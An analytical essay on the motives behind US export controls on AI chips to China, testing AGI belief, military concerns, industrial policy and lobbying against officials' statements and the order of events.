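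Chhabra's remark is the best single piece of evidence about the chip limits because he made it in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT could have shaped his account of the decision. An official who cared only about missiles had little reason to bring up language models then, while one who thought that more compute would keep producing more capable AI had a good reason to. The remark therefore supports the view that he expected compute to bring fast, general progress in AI. It does not show that he expected AGI soon, since he did not mention AGI and an official can worry about language models for other reasons, such as their use in writing propaganda or sifting intercepted messages.

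Sullivan's speech two weeks earlier gives less support to the AGI explanation. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most "over the coming decade", and called leadership in each a national security imperative. He listed AI last among the computing technologies, after chips and quantum information systems. If he had been organising policy around the arrival of AGI within a few years, it would be odd to rank clean energy equally with AI and to think in decades.

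On the other hand, Sullivan called for the largest possible lead only when he discussed export controls, and he justified it by the "foundational nature" of advanced logic and memory chips. Chhabra gave a more practical explanation at Brookings, saying that the government looked for technologies that are hard to copy and where a ban would not hand the market to a company in another country. Chips and the machines that make them meet those criteria better than most goods, so Washington may have been strictest about chips partly because controls on them were more likely to work.

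In an earlier speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2021) presented the contest as one between democracies and autocracies. He said that China had set out to make the internet work for autocracy, and that America had taken for granted its share of world chipmaking capacity, which was more than 35% in 1990. By September 2022 he was asking for the largest possible lead in chips. Better language models may explain this change, but so may the war in Ukraine and the general souring of relations with Beijing. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) puts strategic competition "with an eye toward coexistence" at the centre of Biden's approach. An administration that expected AGI to settle the rivalry soon would have had less reason to plan for long coexistence.

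### What former officials remember

Webster's interviews go beyond the public record. Some interviewees said AGI was explicitly on their minds. Others had worried about particular uses of AI, such as automated hacking, propaganda and new biological weapons, and about uses nobody had yet thought of. The rest were the officials who cited the hypersonic missiles. Some also feared that a country with a powerful AI system could use it to build a better one and so keep extending its lead. That fear is close to the second half of the AGI-imminence belief, the expectation of a large and lasting advantage.

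If these memories are accurate, the AGI explanation passes its hoop test, since at least some people involved held the belief before October 2022. It is harder to say how much the belief mattered. Webster let some of his sources speak anonymously, so a reader can't tell whether the people who thought about AGI wrote the chip limits or only attended a few meetings. Counting them would not help much, because one determined official can have more influence than several who merely agree. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination had been central to getting the policy through.

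In Webster's account, four future White House officials, Chhabra, Matheny, Buchanan and Saif Khan, had ties in 2020 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that Matheny founded. Khan argued in a paper that April that controls on chipmaking equipment would keep China dependent on democracies for the best chips, a plan under which Nvidia would have gone on selling to China. After Biden took office, some officials decided that dependence was not enough and that China should not get the best chips at all. Webster connects the change to uncertainty about what language models might do with vast amounts of computing power.

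Belief in fast AI progress explains this shift well, because selling chips is a bad way to keep a rival dependent if they are about to become much more useful to whoever has them. The missile explanation also fits the timing. In April 2021, while the new team was settling in, the Bureau put seven more Chinese organisations on the Entity List for supporting the military. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing what the officials were reading and writing that year. WIRED describes their 2020 papers as being about compute and cooperation between democracies, and its description doesn't mention AGI.

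Officials who thought only vaguely about AGI in 2022 may also now remember having firmly expected it. Others who did expect AGI may prefer to remember being motivated by concern about missiles, now that the chip policy is under attack.

### Sullivan and the possibility of AGI

Sullivan, whose support the staff needed, seems to have been less convinced than some of them. On The Cognitive Revolution, he called near-term powerful AI a possibility to plan for, but said that he thinks in linear, concrete terms and has trouble with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that keeps building better versions of itself. He therefore found it hard to grasp the idea of a compounding lead, which worried some of Webster's interviewees. He divides the effects of AI into security, economics, society and existential questions, and said that he focuses more on the first three because the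 last is too imponderable for now.

He may still have taken AI seriously early on. He recalled that demonstrations of language models early in his time as national security adviser "definitely made an impression" on him. But his views in 2025 also had other sources. He said he had read and widely shared AI 2027, a scenario published that year in which AI starts to improve itself rapidly within about two years, and had called people to ask how realistic it was. After that, he must find it hard to remember how likely AGI seemed in the summer of 2022.

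In 2022, Sullivan convened a planning exercise in the Situation Room on an AI arms race. It would be better evidence if it came before the October controls, but The Verge gives only the year. When its reporter asked whether any scenario had put company profits ahead of government policy, Sullivan replied that the scenarios had assumed "continuity of the export control policy" and that nobody had imagined the government rolling the controls back. It sounds as though the controls already existed, in which case the exercise came after October and cannot show what officials thought when they designed them. But he might have meant the older controls on Huawei and Chinese chipmakers, or have remembered several exercises as one.

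In the autumn of 2022 the White House also rehearsed its response to a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that the intelligence agencies put the chance of a strike at 50% if Russian lines collapsed and Putin feared losing the war. Nobody has given a figure of this kind for the AGI scenario.

Sullivan's choices in office are more informative. He told ChinaTalk that the controls stayed below the maximum because of the risk of Chinese retaliation, the wish to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and the need to bring allies and companies along. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. Washington could have claimed authority over their machines because they contain American technology, but Sullivan chose to negotiate, and China went on buying equipment in the meantime. This is roughly what someone who gave AGI modest odds and wanted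 the alliance to last would have done, whereas someone who was sure that the next few years would decide the rivalry should have been willing to offend allies.

In the same interview, he also said that a world heading quickly to AGI calls for different policies from one in which AI improves slowly and unevenly, but that the people who design strategy, in government and in the companies, don't work out how confident they are in either. He was talking about late 2025. If the White House worked the same way in 2022, there may never have been a memo showing that belief in near-term AGI influenced its policy, even if it did.

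### Buchanan's two statements

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, can be quoted both for and against the view that belief in near-term AGI drove US policy. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that systems like AGI were close. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* describes him as believing that transformative AI will probably arrive before 2030 and trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take this seriously. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the Klein interview in arguing that both the Biden and Trump administrations used every tool they had to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. But in late 2025 Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies".

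The two statements are compatible. Officials can adopt a policy because they expect AGI soon and also truthfully say that it would be worth having otherwise. Buchanan was saying that the controls are wise whether or not AGI is near. That leaves open whether the government would have adopted them without the belief that it is near, since a good policy can go unadopted for years.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI, and that Sullivan heard them out while most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan himself had come to this view between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the scaling laws, and he called his own position "always maximalist". He also said that the public case for the controls rested on nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the chips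 "before even considering really powerful AI systems", and that everything in it was true. By his account, then, the official reasons were sincere. They were also the ones that would persuade people who had no view on powerful AI.

Ben Buchanan's memory of the conviction about compute can be checked against his summer 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, which told policymakers to focus on computing power instead of data. His expectation of AGI is harder to date. He told Klein that the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, but the interview took place after the team had left.

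Buchanan also rejects part of what the AGI explanation requires. He told ChinaTalk that he would never advise a country to bank its whole future on superintelligence. In his view, a lead in compute only gives a country time, and the country gains nothing if it doesn't use that time. He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used to overrun Europe in the Second. Someone with this view may expect AGI soon and still doubt, much like an ordinary military strategist, that reaching it first is enough.

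He now teaches at Johns Hopkins University and told ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies. Chhabra leads national security policy at Anthropic, Khan works at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and Matheny runs RAND. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits from controls on their chips, and its staff have reason to describe AI as both powerful and close. But these men also want the controls to survive. By late 2025 the Trump administration was letting chips go to China again, so an argument that also persuades people who doubt AGI was more useful. These incentives could lead them to either overstate or understate their belief in near-term AGI, so readers can't simply discount what they say in one direction.

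### The 2024 memorandum and the diffusion rule

By October 2024 everyone in government was familiar with language models, and Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI dealt with them directly. Buchanan, who worked on it, recalled that its introduction described a paradigm shift within AI as well as a shift to AI. Defence and intelligence officials liked to point out that they had funded AI research since the 1980s, he said, and the drafters wanted them to see that the newest commercial models were different. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the memorandum's main message was that America led in building such models but was behind in using them for national security.

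The memorandum tells the Pentagon to adopt existing AI models faster, which is mainly a military aim and makes sense even if the models never improve. A government that thought AGI would decide everything would care most about building it first and guarding the models. The memorandum's order to protect developers from foreign spies fits that belief, but the document as a whole shows only that the White House took general-purpose AI very seriously when it was issued, not that it expected AGI soon.

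The diffusion rule of January 2025 is harder to explain by military competition alone, because much of it applied to countries that are not rivals. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported in December that the coming limits could cap chip sales worldwide, particularly in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* quotes a critic who thought banning sales to China made sense but blocking them to 120 other countries was much harder to justify. Sullivan publicly defended the rule by saying that the United States led the world in AI and "we intend to keep it that way".

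Military competition can partly explain US restrictions on chip sales to friendly countries, because chips sent there can end up in China, as they did through shell companies after 2015. That risk is a reason to demand tight security from foreign data centres, but a much weaker reason to limit how many chips a country may buy once its data centres are secure.

In 2025 Sullivan gave a reason for such limits, though he was discussing Trump's deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, not the rule itself. He supported sales to the Gulf under strict security conditions, but still wanted a cap so that American companies would train their most advanced models at home. He compared the danger of relying on the Gulf to America's old dependence on Middle Eastern oil. The host, Nathan Labenz, raised a different danger, that somebody might set off runaway AI self-improvement in a giant Saudi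 data centre outside American control. Sullivan strongly agreed that the most advanced training should stay out of the Gulf, but did not take up that reason. Support for a cap can therefore come from fear of AGI being developed outside American control or from an ordinary wish not to depend on other countries for something important.

Worries about supercomputers could explain much of the 2022 rule, but they can't explain a licence requirement on the weights of AI models, because weapons designers can simulate a nuclear explosion on restricted chips without a language model. Whoever wrote that requirement was worried about AI itself. A military planner might still have wanted it, to keep a strong model out of Chinese hacking or intelligence work. Of the officials' statements about the rule that imposed it, those reported by TIME go furthest beyond that military motive, because they were about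 the advantage of reaching AGI first.

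## Separating AGI belief from chip industry policy by the order of events

Officials tailor speeches to an audience, and their memories shift, but the dates of what they did are mostly on record. Those dates can rule out some explanations of a policy. A motive can't explain a decision that came before it, and if a motive drives a policy, the policy should change, after some delay, when the motive gets stronger. Fitting the order of events doesn't prove an explanation, because motives often strengthen together. Between 2019 and 2022, for example, officials grew more worried about China, Taiwan and AI all at once.

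The test depends on when officials made their decision, which can be long before the public hears about it. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022 began separately and may need separate explanations, although they look like parts of one plan and the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* introduces them together. Senators had proposed the first version of the Act in June 2020, and Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to a 2025 history of them in The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials.

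### The industrial case

By 2019, the American share of global chipmaking capacity had fallen to 11%, compared with 28% for South Korea and 22% for Taiwan, according to *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. China had doubled its share to 12% in four years.

The most advanced chips, those with the smallest transistors, came from even fewer places. In April 2020 only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea made them, according to Khan and Flynn (2020) in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay foreign factories to make them. Khan (2021) warned in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that if a crisis cut these companies off from those factories, they would entirely lose the ability to produce the most advanced chips. In March 2021 Bob Work, co-chair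 of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to study AI and national security, said that America was "110 miles away", the distance from Taiwan to China, from going from two generations ahead of China in chips to perhaps two behind. He said this in remarks republished by the consulting firm WestExec.

People can find this alarming without having an opinion about AGI. In June 2020 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act. Congress added the bill's programmes to the annual defence bill, which became law in January 2021, but did not fund them until the CHIPS and Science Act.

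The senators introduced their bill months before the pandemic chip shortage began to close car factories around the turn of 2021, so the shortage can't be the reason the bill exists, though many people credit it. *Supporting the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, a report by Guey, Ragheb and other Princeton graduate students, mentions the shortage alongside the renewed interest in making chips at home. The shortage may well be why Congress eventually funded the bill.

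OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, only weeks before the bill, but it would be unreasonable to conclude from the timing that the model prompted the two senators' proposal to subsidise factories. GPT-3 was a research model that few people outside the field had heard of.

Buchanan, who took AI more seriously than most people in the White House, told ChinaTalk that the CHIPS Act is "not an AGI-focused policy at all". He called it a supply chain policy that people can support without believing in AGI or even in very powerful AI. He also credited Chhabra and Khan, two of the main advocates of the chip controls, with working on it. So people who cared a great deal about AI helped the Act along, but the bill was already about seven months old when Biden's team took office. In the title of its fact sheet on the Act, which the Atlantic Council cites, the White House promised that the Act would lower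 costs, create jobs, strengthen supply chains and counter China. The fact sheet lists AI as one of several industries of the future, alongside nanotechnology, clean energy and quantum computing. New factories would also be a slow response to AGI, since a factory started in 2022 takes years to produce its first chips.

Industrial policy can also explain part of the export controls. In June 2021 a White House review of American supply chains recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment and technology to protect the American lead, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Khan and Flynn had explained that such controls help factories at home because world demand for chips doesn't depend on where companies make them, so factories elsewhere will make what China's can't without the tools. They estimated that blocking the tools would cut Chinese companies' share of world capacity from 15.2%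 to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when advanced chips count more heavily.

A ban on selling finished chips has the opposite effect, because American designers lose their Chinese customers to Chinese factories. The June 2021 review had already raised concerns about American companies' dependence on China. The passage quoted in Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that Qualcomm earned two-thirds of its revenue there, Micron 57% and Intel 26%, and warned that Beijing could use this to retaliate. An official who mainly wanted a healthy American chip industry would therefore have favoured the controls on tools and been wary of the ban on chips. This fits Estevez's recollection that the White House wanted to restrict more than the Commerce Department did.

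The October 2022 rule included concessions to industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would refuse most licences by default, but would decide case by case on tools for factories in China owned by American or allied companies. To limit the damage to supply chains, it also issued a temporary licence for making some goods in China for use elsewhere. Industrial worries shaped these details, but they don't explain why the government wanted to stop sales of AI chips to China.

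### The order of events, 2019 to 2022

| Date | AI research and policy proposals | Government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | | Commerce puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| December 2019 | A Georgetown paper calls chipmaking tools the choke point in China's supply of AI chips | |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish their paper on scaling laws | |
| By April 2020 | A second Georgetown paper proposes blocking the tools and continuing to sell chips | The Netherlands declines to renew a licence to ship the most advanced chipmaking machines to China |
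| May 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | Commerce extends the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips |
| June 2020 | | Senators introduce the CHIPS for America Act |
| December 2020 | | Commerce puts the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List |
| January to March 2021 | A third Georgetown paper and the NSCAI's final report recommend blocking tools and still selling most chips | Biden takes office, and his staff start work on tool controls |
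| Late 2021 | | Officials are planning to use the foreign direct product rule against China |
| Early 2022 | | Biden has approved the controls |
| August 2022 | | Pelosi visits Taiwan; Biden signs the CHIPS Act; Commerce restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips |
| October 2022 | | The Bureau publishes the controls |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |

### Controls on Chinese companies came first

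The United States added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The law firm Skadden's *Commerce Department’s New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020) traces the listing to a long-standing American view of Huawei as a security risk, especially in telephone networks. The listing hurt Huawei less than officials had hoped. Gregory Allen told The Wire China that suppliers said their goods weren't American exports because they weren't shipped from the United States.

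The US government responded with the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad based on how they were made. *General Prohibition No. 3*, an official guide to an older version, describes a rule that covers foreign goods made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant that itself depends on such technology. These goods can require an American licence even if no American company handles them. The older version was narrow because it generally applied only to technology that the United States already controlled for national security reasons.

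In May 2020 the government adapted the rule to Huawei. The Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that it would "narrowly and strategically target" the company's supply of chips. For example, TSMC might use American software and machines in Taiwan to make a phone chip that Huawei had designed in China. TSMC now needed an American licence if it knew the chip was for Huawei, even if the chip never entered the United States. In August the Commerce Department (2020) extended the restrictions to more goods made with American technology and added 38 Huawei affiliates to the list. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or software, so such a rule can cover nearly all the world's advanced chips.

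The Trump administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales by ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. By April 2020 the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China, which Khan and Flynn called "a commendable start".

Huawei's listing came eight months before the scaling-laws paper, so that paper can't have inspired it. The later measures followed the paper, but they continued a campaign already under way and targeted a telecoms company and a chipmaker. None of them stopped ordinary Chinese companies from buying AI chips. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre where several of Biden's advisers had worked, the general list of controlled goods covered some kinds of advanced chip but not graphics processors, the type Nvidia sells for AI. Even a strong believer in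 near-term AGI should accept that these early measures had other motives.

### Proposals to keep selling the chips

The people who designed the 2022 controls had earlier proposed something milder. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (December 2019), Khan argued that if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly restricted lithography machines, China would have to import its best AI chips for years. Khan thought these chips mattered because training a leading AI system, such as DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, could cost tens of millions of dollars even with them and far more without them.

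This came out a month before the scaling-laws paper, so the idea of using chips as leverage over AI didn't depend on scaling laws. Researchers already knew that advanced AI needed a lot of compute. The scaling-laws paper added a reason to expect that using even more compute would keep producing better models, which made the chips more valuable to anyone who believed it.

Khan and Flynn wanted chip sales to China to continue for peaceful commercial purposes, with only its military and surveillance agencies refused. They reasoned that a general ban would push Chinese buyers toward Chinese factories and so help build the industry that the controls on chipmaking tools were meant to hold back.

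In January 2021, eight months after GPT-3, Khan still recommended that the United States and its allies "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". The paper describes ways to restrict access to cloud computing and to chips, including those made abroad with American equipment. But Khan wanted to use these restrictions against specific dangers, such as nuclear weapons design, military AI and mass surveillance.

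Two months later the commission took a similar position. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) urges the government to stay two generations ahead of China in chips and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines. It also warns that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would badly hurt American industry. For the most powerful AI chips, it asks only that sellers report their sales to China every quarter and certify that the buyer will not use the chips for human rights abuses. The summary in NSCAI's *Technology Protection* calls export controls, as then designed, "imperfect instruments for the AI competition".

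### The step to a ban on AI chips

Biden's staff began work on tool controls during the transition. At some point they added what The Wire China calls a critical extension, a ban on selling AI chips themselves, backed by the foreign direct product rule so that companies in other countries couldn't sell them either. Two people told the magazine that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The plan was therefore older than Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Sullivan later spoke of how chip shortages had hurt Russia's army. That effect may have strengthened his support for the controls, but it can't be where the idea came from.

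The plan changed within about a year of Khan's last paper. The scaling argument is a good candidate for the reason, because it explains why officials singled out the chips that companies link together to train large models. It has more trouble explaining the delay, since Khan and the commission both published after GPT-3 and still wanted to sell most chips. A supporter can reply that belief in scaling takes time to grow, or that those who already had it only gained influence in 2021. Both replies are plausible, and Buchanan says he held the belief when he arrived, but they are harder to check than the dates of published papers.

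The military explanation fits the same period. Allen's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, published by CSIS, describes a CSET study of 21,088 Chinese military purchasing contracts from April to November 2020. Every AI chip specified in the contracts was American. Allen adds that resellers inside China reliably got chips to the military despite the ban on military buyers. Anyone who knew this in 2021 had a reason to abandon Khan's distinction between peaceful and dangerous customers, whatever they thought about scaling laws.

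Another reason Allen gives explains the timing less well. He argues that China had decided by 2015 to replace foreign chips with its own, so a ban could hardly drive it to do what it was already doing. That may be right, but Khan and Flynn knew about China's plan in 2020, discussed it at length and still recommended selling the chips. The plan can't explain the later ban unless people had started to see it differently.

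The government had also gained a way to enforce a ban on Nvidia's chips, which would have been hard before 2020 because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission before joining the Biden administration, told The Wire China that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". The ban might have come when it did partly because it had become practical, even if nobody's motives had changed.

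Chip industry policy is the weakest of these explanations for the ban. Concern for the American chip industry was near its height in 2021, when the shortage was at its worst and the Senate was debating subsidies. That concern gave officials a reason to protect Nvidia's sales.

The chip size limit in the controls is slight evidence that officials were motivated by AI rather than by a general wish to lead in chips. Triolo, a China technology analyst, complains in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls treated chips of 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced, when leading companies had already moved on to 7 and 5. That definition of the cutting edge was indeed out of date. But Khan had written in 2019 that companies typically make leading AI chips at 16 nanometres and below, so the limit makes more sense if officials wanted to stop China from making AI chips. It also makes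 sense if they just wanted to hold back SMIC, which had recently reached 14 nanometres, so it is much weaker evidence for the AI explanation over that one.

Triolo thinks the 2022 rule was aimed at the processors used to train frontier models. He also says American officials' deeper argument is about a race to superintelligence, which would give the winner a decisive advantage. However, he doesn't say when officials began making that argument, and he was writing in 2026, when they had been making it openly for more than a year.

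### Why October 2022

Biden had approved the controls months before the Bureau published them, so the publication date needs a separate explanation. The Wire China reports several reasons for the timing. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it, while China's ability to make its own chips was still limited. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands on joint controls were going slowly. Then, on 2 August, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island.

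That month the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the H100 to China. A former official said that "steps that were well under way became all the more urgent", and that the controls were not a direct response to the Chinese exercises. This is what we would expect when a motive behind a policy gets stronger. Growing fear of a war over Taiwan sped up controls that already existed on paper.

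The talks with allies only partly explain the timing. Estevez said in October that Washington had been willing to act alone to show its partners that it was serious, and added, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it." That explains why the government didn't wait any longer, but not why it was in a hurry to begin with.

The H100 is the most informative of the three because it was a single product made for AI. Officials who were mainly following the chip shortage or the progress of the CHIPS Act would have had little reason to care about its production schedule, while officials who wanted to slow China's work on large models would have watched it closely. But weapons designers could have used the H100 too, and any official who had decided to ban powerful chips would prefer to do it before the next one went on sale. The timing therefore supports the view that officials cared about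 AI training, but it is weak evidence of whether they expected AGI soon.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the rule and most of a year after Biden's approval, so the public excitement about AI that followed can't explain the controls. It could explain why later governments kept or tightened them, and the rules did get stricter in October 2023. But that update also has a more ordinary cause, which is that Nvidia had redesigned its chips to run just under the 2022 limit on connection speed. CSIS describes the new rule as dropping that limit because companies could get round it so easily. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that with hindsight he would have started with something like the 2023 measure, which takes into account computing power per unit of chip area. If so, officials in 2023 were changing the rule to do what they had originally intended, and the tightening is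 weak evidence that ChatGPT had strengthened their motives.

### Beliefs that a few people held early

Belief in near-term AGI could have influenced the rule even though few people in Washington talked about AGI in 2022, because a few people are enough to draft a rule. The scaling-laws paper and GPT-3 had convinced Buchanan and some of his future colleagues by 2020, more than two years before the public. The date when AI became a common topic is therefore the wrong one to compare with the rule.

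No date could count against this defence if a supporter of the AGI explanation could always claim that somebody privately held the belief just before whichever decision needs explaining. A fair version has to rest on what the same people wrote at the time. The 2019 and April 2020 papers treat AI as one important use of advanced chips, and the 2020 paper lists it beside 5G, drones, surveillance, code-breaking and nuclear weapons. Neither mentions AGI. Together with Buchanan's 2020 article on compute, they show that these people believed compute was important before they joined the government, but not when, if ever, they came to believe AGI was close. Think-tank authors, like officials, had reason to leave AGI out in 2020, so the omission is only mild evidence that they didn't expect it soon.

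A chronology also can't separate belief in steady AI progress from belief in near-term AGI, because the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3 encouraged both. An official who expected decades of steady progress and one who expected AGI by 2030 could have read the same papers in the same months and drafted the same rule.

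## Separating AGI belief from company lobbying in the chip-sales decisions

Company influence is easier to check than officials' private beliefs. Companies must report their federal lobbying spending, they usually make clear what they want, and anyone can see whether they got it. If companies shaped chip policy, the ones with the most influence should have gotten what they wanted, whatever officials thought about AGI.

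### Companies that want opposite things

Testing whether lobbying explains a chip-sales decision requires naming the company involved. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so nearly every export control takes customers away from it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, quotes Nvidia calling the controls "misguided" and arguing that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed tighter controls.

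Companies that build AI models have different interests. Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors are short of chips, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter export controls and warned that China could overtake America if it builds powerful AI first. Talk of a race with China also helps AI developers, because a government that fears losing is more likely to give them contracts, help them get electricity and regulate them lightly. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

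Industry influence can explain a ban on chip sales as well as it can explain the sales themselves. If someone attributes every ban to Anthropic's influence and every sale to Nvidia's, no decision could contradict their explanation.

Nvidia's success in lobbying for chip sales is evidence that officials did not believe in near-term AGI, since an official who thought AGI was near and depended on compute would have blocked the sales. The influence of Anthropic's lobbying is hard to separate from that of belief in AGI, because Anthropic succeeds by persuading officials to hold that belief. An official whom Amodei convinced in 2023 would have supported a ban both because of the lobbying and because they expected AGI.

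### Whether Silicon Valley sold Washington the race

Transformer argues that technology companies pushed the story of an AI race with China because it served them. Its most striking example is from 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. This is good evidence that the story was useful to OpenAI but poor evidence that it worked, since one official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

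Later examples are more public. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Scale and the defence contractor Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

Most of this material is about beating China, however, and little of it is about AGI. Someone with no view on AGI could agree with Wang's advertisement. Companies also seem to have amplified the fear of China rather than started it. Transformer itself dates the fear to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its first example of a company using the fear against regulation is Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony the following year.

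Transformer links the specific idea that AGI was close and would give the winner lasting dominance to a smaller group, including Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the NSCAI, as well as Amodei and two research organisations, CSET and RAND. Both organisations received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about global catastrophes. (It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) The foundation also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close ties to Anthropic. Given these ties, it may well have spread the belief, but it had no chips or models to sell, so its influence isn't lobbying in the ordinary sense.

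A financial interest in a belief doesn't show that the belief is insincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 predicting a contest over AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if investors believe him, but he also loses money if he is wrong, which suggests that he believes his own prediction.

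The companies' claims about AGI can't explain much of the policy in 2021 and 2022, because Buchanan and his colleagues had formed their views about compute from research before they entered government. They could explain more in the following years. Transformer reports that officials grew much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, and by then they were constantly hearing about it from the people who expected to build it.

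Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths to it. An American official who was sure that Beijing was racing to AGI probably didn't get the idea from Chinese government plans. They may have got it from American companies, or from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose chief executive talks about building AGI.

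### What the companies spent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis of disclosure filings by the watchdog group POGO. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

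The split between the companies is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But POGO's percentages imply that all three companies together spent about $6.1 million that quarter, which would leave almost $3 million for Nvidia. Both sources can be right only if they count lobbying spending differently, perhaps because one includes fees paid to outside lobbying firms.

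Estimates of Nvidia's spending on lobbying for chip sales to China vary too. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a campaign led by the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. According to its sources, Teter spoke with officials such as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick several times a day. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) tried to reproduce the $10 million total. The filings showed $4.97 million for Nvidia's own team in 2025, and $3.7 million of the CBS figure had no visible source.

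Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the sales at stake, so spending is a poor measure of influence. A company can report modest lobbying spending while its chief executive talks directly to the president. Donations don't separate the sides either, since Nvidia and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

The timing also suggests that the size of Nvidia's lobbying budget does not explain its wins on chip sales. The companies' combined spending rose fastest in 2026, after Nvidia's main victories, when Congress was considering dozens of AI bills.

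### Nvidia's losses from 2022 to 2024

Nvidia's lobbying mostly failed under Biden. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned sales to China of the A800 and H800, chips Nvidia had redesigned to stay within the 2022 limits.

Four former officials told The Wire China that agencies had argued for months before the decision about how powerful a chip Nvidia should be able to sell. The Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed a limit that, according to one person, would have allowed a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the three other agencies involved rejected it. Raimondo supported other parts of the tightening, and in December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

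The Commerce Department, which has the closest ties to business, offered Nvidia roughly what it wanted, and security officials overruled it. That is strong evidence that lobbying didn't decide the 2023 rule. It is much weaker evidence for the AGI explanation, because the agencies that overruled Commerce were responsible for defence, diplomacy and nuclear weapons, and could have objected to the A800 for military reasons alone.

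Nvidia may also have lobbied badly. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more influence over where the line went if it had accepted that there would be one. Five people said that in private meetings its representatives dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed.

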